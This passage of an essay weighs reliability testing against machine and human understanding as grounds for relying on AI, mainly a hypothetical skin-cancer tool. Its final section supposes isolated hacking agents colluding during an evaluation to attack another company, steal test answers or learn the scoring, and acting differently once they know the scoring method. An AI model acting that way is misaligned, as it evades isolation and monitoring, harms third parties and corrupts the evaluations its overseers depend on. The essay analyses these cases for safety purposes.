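Aviation shows how severe this limit can be. Regulators want any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. If a system fails at a constant rate p, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is about

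e^(−pn)

With p at one in a billion, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches about three billion hours, so engineers would need that many hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met the standard. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers instead work out how each part can fail, add backups, and calculate how likely everything is to fail together. They can do this only because they understand the design. The argument from medicines is therefore strongest where failures are common enough to count and no single failure is catastrophic.

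Reliability can also change after a trial. A clinic might buy a new camera, start seeing different patients, or install an update. Monitoring helps, but some errors are easier to detect than others. If the tool wrongly classifies a mole as melanoma, a biopsy will usually reveal the mistake within days. If it wrongly classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and the clinic may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever.

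Doctors who prescribe lithium manage a similar problem. They don't know exactly how the drug works, but they know a great deal about when it stops being safe. The helpful dose is close to the harmful one, so they take regular blood tests, and they know which other drugs and illnesses make lithium dangerous. London's argument shows that people can do without an account of the mechanism, but not that they can do without knowing when something stops being safe. For an AI system, somebody has to acquire that knowledge.

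That person may not have to be the doctor who uses the tool. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviews arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI whose decisions can't be explained. A doctor who examines the mole herself can catch some of the tool's errors without knowing what caused them.

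### Trusting a system because it understands

Bieger and Thórisson argue that people should check whether a general-purpose system understands what they entrust to it, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet, especially situations that don't exist yet when its developers build it. A system that understands why its methods worked in old situations can adapt them to new ones, whereas one that has only learned patterns may fail in baffling ways after a change too small for a person to notice.

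They add two requirements that matter for safety, that the system should understand its own limitations and that it should be able to improve its understanding when needed. A skin-cancer tool that met the first requirement would flag a blurred photograph or a rare type of mole as something it couldn't assess, instead of choosing the nearest familiar label.

People already use understanding in this way when they decide whom to trust, and Queloz and Beckmann think this is one of the main reasons we have the concept. We want pilots and doctors to have robust competence, meaning the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change. But we usually see only a small part of anyone's past work, mostly under routine conditions, and two people with the same record may differ greatly in how they would handle something new. We can find out more quickly by asking them to explain a principle, answer a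 "what if" question or try a hard case. For example, a driver may know that he should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic who knows how the cooling system works can also say what will happen if the thermostat sticks.

This is a good argument for testing understanding in addition to counting successes. But Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that competence doesn't always come from understanding. They note that Achilles won battles largely through strength and reflexes. A simple smoke alarm doesn't understand fire, but people can rely on it because its task is narrow and they know what sets it off.

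The signs of understanding may also be misleading in a machine. Queloz and Beckmann say that the signs work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to explain, predict and handle hard cases consistently without a good mental model. A language model trained on thousands of textbooks can be much better at giving a good explanation than at applying it, as the experiments on "Potemkin" understanding found. A clinic that interviewed a language model as it would interview a junior doctor could easily overestimate the model's understanding.

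One of their signs of understanding may carry over better. They expect someone who understands a subject to make mistakes that follow a pattern, reflecting the limits of her model, and someone who doesn't to make erratic ones. Patterned mistakes are also easier for other people to guard against. But a shortcut can also produce a pattern. The pneumonia model quite consistently underestimated the risk for patients with asthma, because it had learned from how hospitals treated them.

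Even real understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the clinic's owner has developers adjust the skin-cancer tool to maximise income from biopsies. The tool might recognise melanoma very accurately and still recommend biopsies for harmless moles that look suspicious enough for nobody to object. A better understanding of skin would make it better at choosing those moles, and it would still get full marks on a test of medical knowledge.

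Bieger and Thórisson recognise part of this problem when they say that people need to check whether a highly capable system truly understands its own goals and ours. But a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, just as a confidence trickster understands that his victim wants to keep her savings but still tries to take them. The definition Jacovi and colleagues use has a similar gap, because a system could be capable of keeping a contract and still not keep it. To rely on a system that makes its own plans, people need evidence about what it is trying to achieve as well as what it knows.

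### What people's understanding adds

People who understand a system can find faults that don't show up in its test scores, as Caruana and colleagues did with asthma. They can also contest its decisions and take responsibility for them. Rudin objects to black boxes in courts and hospitals for all of these reasons.

Finding faults is the reason for human understanding that progress in AI is most likely to weaken. The experiments on over-reliance already show that explanations often fail to help people notice errors, and AI systems may come to check results much better than people can. Zhu and colleagues ask what reasons for human understanding would then remain. They group its purposes into four kinds: acting effectively, choosing goals, governing together, and understanding for its own sake. Correcting errors belongs to the first, so better automatic checking would weaken only part of the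 case for human understanding.

In one of their invented examples, a community is choosing between local energy plans. An AI system's forecasts of energy output, land use and reliability are good enough that nobody needs to correct them. At first, the residents want as much energy as possible. After comparing what each plan would do to the land, some may decide that they care more about preserving it, a choice they couldn't have settled with a more accurate forecast alone.

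The reasons for human understanding hold up to different degrees if AI checks results better than people do.

| Reason for people to understand | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing errors | Only where people still add something, or need evidence that the automatic checker works |
| Contesting a decision | Partly: a machine can check whether the data are right, but not settle whether the rule is fair |
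| Taking responsibility | Yes, for as long as institutions hold people responsible |
| Choosing goals and limits | Yes, because a check needs a goal to check against |
| Curiosity | Yes, but it has little to do with safety |

In the first row, "the AI checks better than people" is itself a claim about reliability, with the same weaknesses as any other. If the checker learned from the same photographs as the skin-cancer tool, it may miss the same pale melanomas. People could compare both programs' answers with biopsies without understanding either program, but they would have to know that both might make the same mistakes and collect cases that would reveal them.

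Zhu and colleagues say that responsibility requires an understanding suited to the person's role, along with access to the evidence, authority to decide, and a chance to respond. They cite Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where an organisation makes someone responsible for a system she can't control, so that she absorbs the damage as a car's crumple zone does. A doctor who has to sign off 200 of the tool's answers an hour would be in that position, however good the explanations on her screen. Ignorance doesn't automatically excuse an organisation, which may have a duty to find out what it needs to know.

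Zhu and colleagues don't assume that people will keep authority over everything AI does. Future institutions may assign responsibility differently, so this reason is less permanent than the need to choose goals.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest ways to preserve understanding without slowing the work down. Staff can study recorded cases or practise in a simulation while the system keeps running, unless an immediate decision depends on what they are learning. When a new team takes over a system, its members should show that they can explain the approved limits, name the unresolved problems and say whom to call, rather than just receive the documents. A clinic could adopt this test at little cost, although nobody has yet measured how well their version works.

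### What the skin clinic should ask for

The three reasons for relying on the skin-cancer tool lead to different demands before the clinic switches it on.

| Reason for relying on the tool | Assurance the clinic would need | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | Trials on patients like the clinic's own, with separate results for rare melanomas and different skin colours; follow-up of patients sent home | Conditions too rare to test, and changes since the trial |
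| It understands melanoma | Tests on unfamiliar and altered images; evidence that what it has learned about the disease drives its answers | How often it fails in practice, and whether it pursues the right goal |
| People understand it | Developers who can trace a fault; staff who know when not to use it; reasons that a patient can challenge | Faults that no person would recognise, and staff who accept a convincing explanation of a wrong answer |

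The trials should matter most here because the tool has one narrow task, biopsies can show whether many of its answers were right, and the clinic can count its failures. A tool that did badly in good trials would be unsafe however well anyone understood it.

The other two kinds of evidence help most where the trials include few cases. The trial had only ten pale melanomas, so it would be useful to know whether the tool relies mainly on dark pigment. Developers could test this by lightening the moles in photographs of known melanomas. If the tool then classified most of them as harmless, the clinic would have a strong reason to send pale moles straight to a doctor. If it didn't, that would be only mildly reassuring, because an artificially lightened mole is not the same as a real pale melanoma.

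The reliability argument depends on a modest form of human understanding. Someone at the clinic needs to know which patients and conditions the trials covered, and notice when the clinic's own no longer match. The doctors don't need to know how the network computes its answers, and nobody has to decide whether it understands cancer.

### An attack during a test

The clinic can rely so heavily on trials because its tool only labels photographs. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, are harder to test safely. For example, a company might evaluate the hacking abilities of many agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other, and some of them could work together to break into another company's systems.

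Investigators would need to know which agents took part, how they worked together, and what they were trying to do. They could learn the first two from records of the agents' actions and messages.

The purpose of the attack would be harder to establish because that requires understanding the agents themselves, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they made their decisions. But knowing the purpose would help the company prevent another attack. If the aim was to steal the test answers, the company could store them more securely. That would do little to prevent another attack if the aim was to find out how the test was scored.

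Testing systems before relying on them would not prevent this kind of harm, because the harm happens during the test. Evidence that the agents understood computer security would not be reassuring either, since that knowledge makes them dangerous. The comparison with medicines also fails here, because lithium doesn't behave differently depending on how researchers score its trial, but an agent that discovers the scoring method might. Its score would then predict its behavior in use less reliably.

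Automatic monitoring might catch the agents' messages before the attack. But to set it up, people would have to decide in advance what the agents were not allowed to do, and understand the agents well enough to anticipate that they might try to communicate.
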